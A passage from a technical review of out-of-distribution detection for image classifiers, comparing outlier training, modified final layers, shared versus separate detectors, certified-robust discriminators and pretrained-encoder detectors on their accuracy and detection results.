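Wu and colleagues call the third mechanism distribution shift. In the same example, the uniform-target loss moves the outlier at (6, 0) left towards the midpoint between the classes, and it passes through (2, 0), the centre of the first class, on the way. The classifier must then assign high confidence to the real members of that class and low confidence to an outlier with nearly the same features. Raising the outlier's energy moves it along the same path.

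Wu and colleagues simulated this with points that could move independently. In a real network, the features of all images depend on shared weights, so an outlier may not follow such a direct path. They also plotted the features of trained networks in two dimensions. Outlier Exposure pushed outliers towards the centre and stretched the known classes into thinner clusters, while energy training left the clusters intact, with outliers close to them. The plots fit their explanation, but reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can distort distances.

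Their own method, in-distribution compatible outlier exposure (ICE), replaces the final layer with a learned centre **m**ᵢ for each class and a learned covariance *C* shared by all the classes. The score for class *i* is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance:

*h*ᵢ(*z*) = −(*z* − **m**ᵢ)ᵀ*C*⁻¹(*z* − **m**ᵢ)

The classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre. Training adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy. For an ID image, it adds −*h*_y(*z*), which pulls the image towards its own class's centre. For an outlier, it adds −log[1 − exp(maxᵢ *h*ᵢ(*z̃*))], which pushes the outlier away from the nearest centre. With the centres and variances of the earlier example, the outlier at (6, 0) would hardly move, because it is already far from the nearest centre.

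Training from scratch with ICE raised accuracy from 95.11% to 96.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.01% to 77.74% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, ICE had an FPR95 of 3.33%, compared with 4.03% for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, it detected outliers slightly less well, with an FPR95 of 34.95% compared with 31.84% for Outlier Exposure.

Wu and colleagues tested parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10:

| Loss | Final layer | Accuracy (%) | FPR95 (%) |
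|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Linear | 94.13 | 4.12 |
| Energy | Class centres | 93.95 | 4.01 |
| Binary cross-entropy | Linear | 95.81 | 4.48 |
| ICE without the pull towards the centre | Class centres | 90.44 | 35.58 |
| ICE | Class centres | 96.38 | 3.33 |

Replacing the final layer, which was meant to fix false likelihood, did not improve accuracy by itself. Binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, closed most of the gap between energy training and ICE with the ordinary final layer. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the contradictory-gradient explanation. But binary cross-entropy also changes how the network learns the known classes, so the improvement may not come from its treatment of outliers.

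ICE shows that a network trained with outliers can be more accurate than an ordinary one, but the outliers may not have caused the gain. The new final layer and the pull towards the class centres might help without them, and Wu and colleagues did not report results for a network with those two changes and no outliers.

### Changing the loss or final layer without outliers

A classifier can also train for detection using only ID images, which avoids the problem of choosing outliers. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, start from the rule

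*p*(*y* | in, *x*) = *p*(*y*, in | *x*) / *p*(in | *x*)

where "in" means that the image is in-distribution. An unfamiliar image might have a joint probability of only 0.09 for its best class and a 0.10 probability of being in-distribution. Dividing the two gives 0.9, so the classifier looks confident even though the image is probably OOD.

Generalized ODIN sets each logit to *h*ᵢ(*x*)/*g*(*x*). The numerator measures how well the image fits class *i*, using an inner product, a Euclidean distance or a cosine similarity. The denominator is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the penultimate features. The detector uses either the largest *h*ᵢ or *g* as its score. IsoMax, a loss designed for detection, also computes logits from distances to learned class centres.

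Like ODIN's temperature, *g* leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so any loss of accuracy must come from training. Suppose the three values of *h* are 4, 3 and 1. Lowering *g* from 1 to 0.5 doubles the logits and raises the top class's probability from 70.5% to 87.9%. The network can reduce its loss this way without learning to separate the classes any better. Hsu and colleagues suggest that this may explain why accuracy fell.

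With cosine similarity, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10, but from 78.5% to 75.8% on CIFAR-100. The Euclidean version reached 76.2% on CIFAR-100. Adding heavy dropout, which randomly disables features during training, reduced the cosine version's accuracy loss to one percentage point but made detection worse for both versions, so here the researchers had to choose between accuracy and detection.

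*Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability* also tests a cosine final layer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.6 points in all eight combinations of network and training set. Outlier Exposure had a less consistent effect in the same paper.

Generalized ODIN sometimes lowers accuracy without improving detection. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the cosine version and a small change to each test image together cut FPR95 for house numbers from 81.1% to 23.0%. But Hsu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-34 on larger photographs from 173 classes and tested it on photographs from other classes in the same collection. In that test, the method lowered AUROC from 75.1% to 69.8% and accuracy from 73.6% to 72.2%. That result would not have appeared on the easier test sets used in much of this literature.

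Logit normalisation changes only the loss. It divides the vector of logits by its length before applying the softmax:

−log softmax_y(*v* / (τ‖*v*‖))

where τ is a fixed temperature. Under ordinary cross-entropy, a network that already labels an image correctly can reduce its loss further by making all the logits larger. Here doubling them has no effect, because their length doubles too. This removes one cause of overconfidence.

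The next table, from Wu, Ye and colleagues, compares several training methods with an ordinary ResNet-18 scored by MSP. Rotation prediction trains the network to recognise both an image's class and how far it has been rotated. Virtual outlier synthesis creates artificial outliers from the features of ID images. OEST* fine-tunes a trained classifier with altered ID images. The average AUROC covers six OOD sets, and the last column gives AUROC for CIFAR-100 networks tested on CIFAR-10 images. All figures are percentages.

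| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 average AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 average AUROC | AUROC on CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 95.06 | 89.83 | 77.25 | 78.60 | 78.47 |
| Generalized ODIN | 94.70 | 93.38 | 74.46 | 82.83 | 73.04 |
| Logit normalisation | 94.30 | 95.27 | 76.34 | 80.51 | 74.57 |
| Rotation prediction | 95.35 | 95.31 | 76.03 | 84.41 | 71.11 |
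| Virtual outlier synthesis | 94.31 | 89.79 | 77.20 | 81.19 | 79.14 |
| OEST* | 94.97 | 96.30 | 77.63 | 88.03 | 75.22 |

Logit normalisation lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100. Generalized ODIN again lost much more on CIFAR-100, at 2.8 points. Rotation prediction raised accuracy on one training set and lowered it on the other.

Retraining helped less on near-OOD images than it did on average. Four of the five retrained CIFAR-100 networks detected CIFAR-10 images less well than the ordinary one, by three to seven points. These four had higher averages mostly because they did better on test sets such as handwritten digits and house numbers. Someone who needs to detect new classes that resemble the old ones could get both lower accuracy and worse detection by switching to one of these methods.

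### Attempts to keep the accuracy

OEST*, from Wu, Ye and colleagues, is the most successful method in that table at keeping accuracy on both training sets. It makes its own outliers by rotating, blurring, adding noise to or otherwise altering the ID images, and then fine-tunes for ten epochs. For an ID image *x* and an altered image *x*′, the extra loss is

−log σ((*E*(*x*′) − *E*(*x*)) / β)

where σ is the logistic function and β a scale setting. The loss depends only on the difference between the two energies, so it has no fixed margins. An earlier version that used Liu and colleagues' squared hinges had 76.87% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 77.63% for OEST* and 77.25% for the original network.

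Wu, Ye and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the change. If energy defines a probability density, then log *p*(*x*) = −*E*(*x*) − log *Z*, where *Z* makes the density integrate to one. Fine-tuning also changes *Z*, so lowering an image's energy does not necessarily make the image more probable under the model. *Z* cancels when one image's log density is subtracted from another's, leaving only the difference in their energies. This justifies comparing energies, but it doesn't by itself explain why classification accuracy improved.

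*Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability* identifies a different problem with altered images. A slightly blurred dog is still recognisably a dog, but a severely blurred one may not be. When the researchers treated all corrupted images as outliers, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.2% to 76.6%. They then set a separate target for each type and severity of corruption, based on how often an ordinary network labelled such images correctly. If the network was right 60% of the time on a certain blur, the target was 0.60 for the true class, with the other 0.40 spread over the remaining 99 classes.

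With these softer targets, accuracy was 79.21%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 79.28%, while average FPR95 fell from 74.8% to 14.0%. This is good evidence that some of the accuracy loss came from giving recognisable images the wrong target rather than from training for detection itself. The average FPR95 is less reliable because FPR95 varied greatly between OOD sets and the sets included resized photographs, which can be unusually easy to detect.

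*AOE* (2026) applies a similar idea to real outliers. It replaces the uniform target with the network's own prediction, softened by a learned temperature. At a temperature of 2, predicted probabilities of (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) give a target of about (0.47, 0.22, 0.18, 0.13). The gradient that reduces the first class's lead over the second is then 0.30, compared with 0.55 for the uniform target, so each outlier disturbs the classifier less. The paper proves that the best finite temperature shrinks a separation margin less than a uniform target does, but this does not guarantee higher test accuracy.

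Recent papers still treat the loss of accuracy as a problem. *BootOOD* (2025) says that making the main classifier accommodate a wide variety of outliers can lower ID accuracy, and creates artificial outliers from the classifier's own features instead. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies networks whose weights are a learned average of several sets of weights. With Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100, averaging gave 69.94% accuracy, compared with 73.94% for ordinary fine-tuning. A small correction to the averaged weights raised accuracy to 72.69% and improved detection. All three networks were trained with outliers, so the four-point gap reflects the effect of averaging, not of the outliers.

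Constrained training addresses accuracy more directly. Instead of adding the two losses with a fixed λ, it minimises the outlier loss subject to

ID loss ≤ τ

where τ is now the largest classification loss the designer will accept. This makes the priority explicit, but the limit applies to the training images. A network can satisfy it and still lose accuracy on new ones.

*Unleashing Mask* (2023) suggests that ordinary training can work against detection. In its experiments, FPR95 with the energy score was lowest partway through training. In one, detection was good at epoch 60 and then got worse while test loss was still falling. The images the network learned after that point were mostly atypical members of their classes. Learning them made the features more varied and the network more confident on OOD images.

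Their first remedy fine-tunes the finished network to forget those images. It randomly removes some of the weights, measures the classification loss of the resulting network, and uses that value as a target *L**. Training then minimises |*L* − *L**|, which raises the loss *L* whenever it is below the target. The researchers acknowledge that forgetting rare but genuine examples could reduce accuracy.

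The second version leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and learns a mask that switches some of them off when the system computes the detection score. The label still comes from the complete network, so ID accuracy cannot change. But the mask affects layers throughout the network, so the system must run each image through nearly all of it twice.

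## Shared and separate networks compared

A system that runs each image through a network twice, once for the label and once for the detection score, could use two separate networks instead. Training the detector would then leave the classifier's labels unchanged. If the two tasks compete within a shared representation, separate networks should also do better on at least one of them.

### The same discriminator trained both ways

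*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests this with its binary discriminator, whose single output estimates the probability that an image is in-distribution. The outliers for training come from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its output would be

*p*(in | *x*) = *p*(*x* | in) *p*(in) / [*p*(*x* | in) *p*(in) + *p*(*x* | out) *p*(out)]

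Unlike the density of familiar inputs alone, this takes account of where the outliers lie, but only the outliers used in training.

In the separate version, the discriminator and an ordinary classifier are two Wide ResNets with no shared layers. In the shared version, one Wide ResNet has *K* class logits and one extra output for the discriminator, and training adds the discriminator's loss to the usual cross-entropy. Both versions use the same network design, training schedule and data augmentation.

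The detection score combines the discriminator with the classifier's softmax probabilities *p*(*y* | *x*, in):

*S*(*x*) = *p*(in | *x*) · [max *p*(*y* | *x*, in) − 1/*K*] + 1/*K*

An image scores high only if the discriminator accepts it and the classifier is confident about its class. The table gives accuracy and FPR95 in percent, with FPR95 averaged over seven OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100. The first row uses MSP.

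| Source of the label | Source of *p*(in \| *x*) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 95.16 | 53.01 | 77.16 | 67.57 |
| Ordinary network | Separate network | 95.16 | 21.40 | 77.16 | 41.94 |
| Shared network | Shared network | 95.28 | 16.06 | 77.35 | 33.06 |
| Ordinary network | Shared network | 95.16 | 15.96 | 77.16 | 33.38 |

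The paper concludes that sharing benefits both tasks. With sharing, the classifier labels 12 more images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 19 more on CIFAR-100, out of 10,000 each, which are gains of 0.12 and 0.19 percentage points. The paper calls the ordinary classifier "significantly worse", but both gains are smaller than the standard error from the choice of test images alone, about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. The result is still direct evidence against a general trade-off, because competition in the shared layers should have lowered accuracy.

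The last row matters most to someone who already has a classifier. This system requires a second network because it takes its labels from the ordinary network and uses the shared one only for *p*(in | *x*). It detects out-of-distribution inputs about as well as when the shared network does both jobs. The discriminator therefore benefits from learning to classify during training, even if another network supplies the labels.

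Sharing helps detection more with some scores than with others. With the discriminator's output alone as the score, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 32.5% for the separate network and 31.9% for the shared one, a much smaller gap than in the table. Combining the separate discriminator with the ordinary classifier made detection worse, mainly on house numbers, where FPR95 rose from 14.3% to 69.4%.

This can happen because the combined score depends on the value of *p*(in | *x*) as well as its ranking. Suppose a CIFAR-100 image has *p*(in | *x*) = 0.99 and a top class probability of 0.30, while an outlier has *p*(in | *x*) = 0.40 and a top class probability of 0.90. The discriminator ranks them correctly, but their combined scores are 0.297 and 0.366, so the combined score ranks the outlier as more in-distribution.

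Both discriminators detected near-OOD images poorly. After training on CIFAR-100, the separate one accepted 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images and the shared one 95.3%. A random score would accept 95%, and MSP from the ordinary classifier accepted 80.6%. The low averages come from easier datasets such as house numbers, classroom scenes and artificial noise.

The same experiments tested other ways of training with outliers. Adding one background class for all outliers gave accuracies of 95.21% and 77.61% on the two training sets, and Outlier Exposure gave 95.06% and 77.19%. Energy fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 94.13% and 73.47%, although the paper proves that the optimal solution to the energy loss has the same class probabilities as an ordinary classifier. Detection would not conflict with classification given unlimited data and perfect training, so the 3.7-point loss must come from how a real network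 learns from a limited training set.

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested a background class on photographs of apple leaves with five possible diagnoses. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, rose from 93.4% to 94.4%, and the AUROC for detecting flowers rose from 41.5% to 99.9%. The network with the background class also treated each class as a separate yes-or-no question. That change alone raised accuracy to 94.2%, so the outliers added little to accuracy but did not visibly harm it.

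### Building a guarantee into the classifier

Separate networks have a clearer advantage when the detector must resist deliberate attack. An attacker can make a classifier confident about an OOD image by changing the image imperceptibly. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure, changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers as OOD fell from 97.6% to 3.7%.

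Unlike testing more attacks, interval bound propagation can prove that none will succeed, because it calculates a range that must contain every possible output. Suppose a unit multiplies two pixel values by 2 and −3 and adds the results. If both pixels are 0.5, the output is −0.5. If each can move by 0.01, the largest output is 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.49 = −0.45 and the smallest is −0.55. Each later layer calculates its ranges from those of the layer before it, up to the final output.

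The ranges are always valid, but they can become much too wide. Each layer treats its inputs as if they could all take their worst values at once, even when no single image could produce those values together. In a deep network, the final range may be too wide to prove anything.

Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD, applies these bounds to the classifier itself. For each outlier, it bounds the difference between every pair of logits and trains the network to keep the largest bound small. This works only in fairly shallow networks. On CIFAR-10, the version they recommend reached 90.1% accuracy. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) puts GOOD's accuracy at about 91%, well below the 95.0% of an ordinary ResNet-18.

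This loss came from choosing a network shallow enough for the bounds to work, not from the guarantee itself. An ordinary network of GOOD's design also had 90.1% accuracy, and on house numbers GOOD was more accurate, at 96.3% against the ordinary network's 95.5%. The restriction to shallow networks becomes more serious with more classes. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

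In GOOD, guaranteed detection improves as ordinary detection gets worse. Without bounds, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images was 92.9%, but the guaranteed AUROC, computed by assigning every OOD image the highest confidence the bounds allow, was zero. Applying the bounds to the easiest 80% of outliers gave an ordinary AUROC of 85.6% and a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3%. Applying them to all outliers gave 70.0% and 54.2%. Classification accuracy hardly changed across the three versions.

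### Moving the guarantee to a separate discriminator

In ProoD, Meinke and colleagues' method, the classifier can be of any depth. A separate discriminator with five convolutional layers provides the guarantee for out-of-distribution detection. The discriminator is trained first, with interval bounds on the outliers, and its weights are then kept fixed.

ProoD assumes that an OOD image carries no information about the known classes, so each class should get a probability of 1/*K*. The final output is a weighted average of the classifier's prediction and this uniform one:

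*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*, in) *p*(in | *x*) + (1 − *p*(in | *x*)) / *K*

The second term is the same for every class and disappears when one class's probability is subtracted from another's:

*p*(*a* | *x*) − *p*(*b* | *x*) = *p*(in | *x*) · [*p*(*a* | *x*, in) − *p*(*b* | *x*, in)]

Whenever *p*(in | *x*) is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so the order of the classes cannot change. Suppose there are ten classes, the classifier gives its top class 0.9, and *p*(in | *x*) is 0.2. The final probability of that class is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.26. No other class can have more than 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.10, so the label stays the same but with much lower confidence. All the classes would tie only if *p*(in | *x*) were 0, and the logistic function that produces this probability never reaches zero, apart from rounding.

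The guarantee follows from the same formula. The classifier's probability cannot exceed 1, so the final confidence cannot exceed

*p*(in | *x*) + (1 − *p*(in | *x*)) / *K*

If the interval bounds guarantee that no permitted change can raise *p*(in | *x*) above 0.2, the final confidence stays at or below 0.28, even if the attacker fools the classifier completely. The calculation needs a bound on one output instead of on every pair of classes.

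ProoD also lowers confidence on images extremely far from the training data, where ordinary networks of this type tend towards complete confidence. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and the features entering it are never negative. As an image moves farther away in almost any direction, those features grow, so *p*(in | *x*) approaches zero and the class probabilities approach 1/*K*.

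The formula preserves the labels of any classifier, but ProoD trains its classifier with Outlier Exposure, applied to the combined output after the discriminator is fixed. Only the discriminator is independent, so the classifier's accuracy can change for the same reasons as in other outlier training. The table gives accuracy in percent. Restricted ImageNet contains nine groups of animals, and the GOOD figure is for a network that Meinke and colleagues retrained with outliers from OpenImages.

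| Training set | Ordinary | Outlier Exposure | ProoD | GOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.01 | 94.91 | 94.99 | 87.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.38 | 77.25 | 77.16 | – |
| Restricted ImageNet | 96.34 | 97.10 | 97.25 | – |

ProoD's accuracy stays close to Outlier Exposure's throughout. Both lose a little accuracy on CIFAR-100 and gain on Restricted ImageNet, which suggests that training the classifier on outliers accounts for most of the change. The formula works with any classifier, so someone who needs exactly the original labels could pair the discriminator with an ordinary classifier. However, Meinke and colleagues found that training the two parts completely separately gives weaker guarantees.

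The discriminator does poorly without the classifier. On Restricted ImageNet, its AUROC for detecting flowers was 81.5%, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary classifier's confidence and 96.9% for the complete system. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, its AUROC for detecting smooth artificial noise was 29.6%, much worse than chance. The discriminator is useful for images on which an attacker has misled the classifier.

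A constant Δ, added to the discriminator's logit, sets the balance between ordinary and guaranteed detection. The discriminator is trained as if ID images and worst-case outliers were equally common, so *p*(in | *x*) tends to be low even for familiar images. Adding Δ multiplies the odds of being in-distribution by exp(Δ). For CIFAR-10, Meinke and colleagues chose Δ = 3, which raises a probability of 0.2 to 0.83 and the guaranteed limit on confidence from 0.28 to 0.85. Raising Δ does not change the order in which the classes are ranked.

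The resulting guarantees are modest. For flowers, the guaranteed AUROC was 57.5%, while Outlier Exposure provided no guarantee. With the CIFAR-100 network, the guaranteed AUROC for house numbers was only 19.7%. Meinke and colleagues also report that no current method, including theirs, can guarantee a useful FPR95 under attack.

### Detectors that never use the classifier

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. After training on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector uses the reconstruction error as its score. Deep-SVDD, a one-class model, learns features of the training images and the smallest sphere that holds most of those features, and treats anything outside the sphere as OOD. Neither method needs the classifier or any outliers.

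*A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) compares both with detectors that use a CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives FPR95 in percent on 1,000 images from each set.

| Detector | Uses the classifier | Handwritten digits | VOC12 photographs | ImageNet photographs | Internet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Yes | 28.2 | 17.8 | 24.7 | 30.3 |
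| Mahalanobis | Yes | 8.9 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 76.5 |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 18.5 | 23.4 | 31.1 | 24.6 |
| Autoencoder | No | 0.0 | 56.1 | 53.5 | 93.6 |
| Deep-SVDD | No | 59.8 | 51.6 | 58.6 | 97.9 |

The autoencoder detected every handwritten digit but accepted more than half of the photographs in each of the other sets. Both independent detectors performed at about chance level on the internet photographs. The other three detectors had an advantage because they used some OOD images for training or calibration, but these gaps are too large to dismiss.

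A separate detector is also unaffected by changes to the classifier. When Song and colleagues retrained the classifier to resist attacks on ID images, FPR95 on the VOC12 photographs rose from 17.8% to 65.3% for ODIN and from 10.8% to 63.5% for the Mahalanobis score. It stayed at 56.1% for the autoencoder and 51.6% for Deep-SVDD, so both now had a lower FPR95 than the detectors that relied on the classifier.

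Reconstruction fails on photographs, and better models do not solve the problem. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that an expressive autoencoder can rebuild some OOD inputs accurately. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that the same applies to diffusion models. If the OOD images are sufficiently easier to restore from noise than the familiar ones, even a perfectly trained model reconstructs them with lower error. The paper's detector therefore also measures how strongly the model's internal features respond to small changes in the image. It raised average AUROC by about six points over the strongest earlier method and ran more than thirty times faster.

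The performance of that earlier method, EigenScore, indicates the standard diffusion detectors had reached. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) lists its published AUROC as 88.0% with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data, and 64.2% with the two swapped. MSP from a trained ResNet-50 reached 88.5% and 74.1%. Another diffusion detector, which hides parts of an image and fills them in, reached 99.2% on house numbers but only 60.7% on CIFAR-100 images, because it can fill those in almost as well as the images it trained on.

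Engineers also use autoencoders as "watchdogs" that stop unfamiliar images before they reach a classifier. *Generatively Augmented Neural Network Watchdog for Image Classification Networks* (Bui, Amigo and Marks, 2021) describes three designs. A disjointed watchdog is a separate network, a symbiotic one shares a network with the classifier, and a multi-tiered one applies several detectors in sequence.

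Bui and colleagues tested the multi-tiered design on 12,600 photographs of German traffic signs and 20,000 CIFAR images. The autoencoder accepted an image if its reconstruction had a structural similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. Four example signs scored between 0.89 and 0.97, but one of four example CIFAR images scored 0.86 and would have passed. They therefore trained a second network to recognise artificial images that the autoencoder would accept. The combination clearly improved results on the mixed images. They did not run the symbiotic design, so this experiment does not show whether sharing the network would have reduced accuracy.

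### A second pretrained encoder

A separate detector can take its features from an encoder (a network that turns images into features) already trained on a much larger collection than the classifier's training set. Bhuyan tested DINOv2, CLIP and a pretrained ResNet-50 as encoders. The simplest detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of its nearest neighbours among the training images. EncMin2L fits diffusion models to the features of all three encoders. The table compares these detectors' AUROC, in percent, with that of scores from a ResNet-50 trained to classify CIFAR-10.

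| Score | Source of features | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Trained classifier | 91.6 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| Mahalanobis | Trained classifier | 95.7 | 83.0 | 98.1 | 95.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | DINOv2 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | CLIP | 93.0 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | Pretrained ResNet-50 | 97.0 | 77.5 | 93.6 | 99.0 |
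| EncMin2L | All three encoders | 95.1 | 94.2 | 96.3 | 99.9 |

The 2020 result has reversed for some separate detectors. DINOv2 beats MSP by nine points on CIFAR-100 images, and by 19 points (93.0% against 74.1%) when CIFAR-100 is the training set and the OOD images come from CIFAR-10. The pretrained ResNet-50, however, is much worse than MSP on CIFAR-100 images, so adding a second encoder does not guarantee better detection than MSP.

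DINOv2 performs worst on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, because its features change little when an image becomes blurred or noisy. Bhuyan treats this as a blind spot, but many operators would want the detector to accept these covariate-shifted inputs.

EncMin2L is designed to detect every kind of shift. For each encoder, it calculates what share of familiar images are at least as unusual as the new one, then uses the smallest share as the score. A single encoder can therefore flag an image, but each one also adds false alarms. If three encoders gave independent results, each could reject only 1.7% of familiar images to keep the total at 5%. This may be why removing the ResNet-50 improved detection of CIFAR-100 images from 94.3% to 95.3%. Removing it also reduced detection of corrupted images from 96.1% to 83.4%.

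One of Bhuyan's most striking comparisons is misleading because it treats photographs of faces as out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which includes men and women among its classes. The classifier's Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 28.2% on this test. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* leaves out the face test because of this overlap.

General-purpose encoders can also lack the distinctions a specialised task needs, as DINOv2 did for new tissue types in the colon experiment in "Domain Feature Collapse".

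Larger encoders improve the results further. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fitted one Gaussian to the features of all the training images, without labels. With the small, base and large versions of DINOv3, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images was 86.4%, 92.3% and 97.0%. On two difficult near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200, the average AUROC rose from 70.7% to 79.7% and then 88.7%. With the largest encoder, a small diffusion model fitted to the same features came within a point of the Gaussian, so the encoder mattered much more than the detector.

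Barkley and colleagues have in mind an encoder that already does the main task with its weights frozen, so the detector shares the classifier's features but cannot change them. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests such a system on ImageNet. With DINOv2, classification accuracy was 86.0%, about ten points above a standard ResNet-50, and a nearest-neighbour detection score had an average AUROC of 92.2%. Anyone who adds DINOv2 to a ResNet-50 purely as a detector could therefore consider using it for classification too, which would remove the need for the ResNet-50 and let the detector and classifier share features again.

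### What a separate detector costs

The table lists what each arrangement adds to an existing classifier. The encoders also required data for their original training, although most users never have to supply it.

| Detector | Extra computation per image | Extra memory | Extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output on a shared network | Almost none | Almost none | Outliers |
| Discriminator in a second Wide ResNet | One full pass | A second network | Outliers |
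| ProoD's discriminator | One pass through five layers | 11 MB | Outliers |
| Gaussian on a second encoder | One encoder pass | The encoder, a mean and a covariance | None |
| EncMin2L | Three encoder passes and six likelihood calculations | Three encoders and 285 million parameters | None |
| Diffusion model that fills in hidden parts | About 10,000 passes | The diffusion model | None |

ProoD's discriminator takes less than a third as much memory as its classifier, while GOOD's shallow network takes 135 MB. EncMin2L has 285 million parameters, not counting the encoders, which is more than ten times as many as a ResNet-50. Nearest-neighbour scores have few parameters but require storing the training features. For 50,000 images with 768 DINOv2 features each, that is 38 million numbers, compared with about 590,000 for a Gaussian's covariance.

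Shah left generative detectors out of the apple-leaf comparison partly to avoid training another network. That objection has weakened. *SCOPED* (2025) cut the number of passes through a diffusion model by an order of magnitude, and Barkley and colleagues list it at two forward passes and two derivative calculations. However, its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images was 47.7%, slightly worse than chance. Barkley and colleagues' own diffusion detector works on an encoder's features instead of pixels. It has about eight million parameters, trains in two minutes on one graphics card and adds 5.4 milliseconds when attached to a four-billion-parameter language model.

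Bui and colleagues point out that a watchdog can also save computation, since the classifier never has to process a rejected image. But if the watchdog accepts 95% of familiar images and unfamiliar ones are rare, the classifier skips only about one image in twenty. The watchdog then saves computation overall only if it uses less than about a twentieth as much per image as the classifier.

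## Do more accurate classifiers detect better?

People who add a detector to a classifier often start with a network that someone else trained only for accuracy. A read-only score doesn't change that accuracy, but how well it detects depends on the features and logits that the training produced. Early evidence suggested that training for accuracy also made those features better for detection.

### The early evidence

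*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) studied how well image classifiers recognise when an image belongs to none of their classes. This ability correlated strongly with accuracy on the known classes. The correlation held across network designs and training losses, and on both ImageNet and the usual smaller benchmarks.

They then trained classifiers to higher accuracy, used the largest logit as the detection score, and got the best results known at the time on several benchmarks. When they improved the accuracy of the previous best method in the same way, its detection results differed only marginally from those of the largest logit. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because detection improved after they changed the training. But better training changes the features in many ways, so the higher accuracy may not be what improved detection.

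Krumpl and colleagues describe a similar result by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, who found a positive correlation between accuracy and detection performance across many pretrained networks, scored mainly by MSP. Both studies compared networks of different designs and sizes and used only a few detectors. A larger network might classify and detect better because of its size, even if accuracy has no effect on detection.

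### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl and colleagues removed that difficulty by keeping the design and the data fixed. All 56 of their networks are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, and none was tuned for OOD detection. One uses the original training recipe and is 76.19% accurate. Fifteen were trained adversarially, on images altered to mislead the network. Another 22 were trained on images altered or mixed in various ways, seven first learned features by comparing images, ten used newer recipes that combine several techniques, and one kept random filters in its convolutional layers.

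They tested each network with 21 detectors and retuned any adjustable detector settings for each network. The eight OOD sets included near-OOD and far-OOD photographs, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and artificial images.

They measured the relationship with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if one has no overall tendency to rise or fall with the other. Among networks up to the original's accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Among those above it, the correlation was −0.082, and across all the networks it was 0.04. Detection therefore tended to improve with accuracy up to the original network's level, then showed a weak tendency to get worse, a change that can't be seen from the overall correlation.

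Adversarial training accounts for much of the rise. In one series of networks listed by Krumpl and colleagues, as the alterations used in training grew larger, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2% and AUROC, averaged over detectors and OOD sets, fell from 88.9% to 74.5%. The same change in training lowered both, so raising accuracy in some other way might not improve detection. Three networks trained by other methods all have an accuracy of 75.3%, but their average AUROCs are 84.1%, 87.5% and 89.0%.

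### How strong is the decline?

A correlation of −0.082 is very weak. Its square is 0.007, so the accuracy ranking accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the AUROC ranking. Krumpl and colleagues report that the correlation is statistically significant. A correlation this weak could not be significant with only the 27 networks at or above the original accuracy, so the figure must pool the separate results of each detector.

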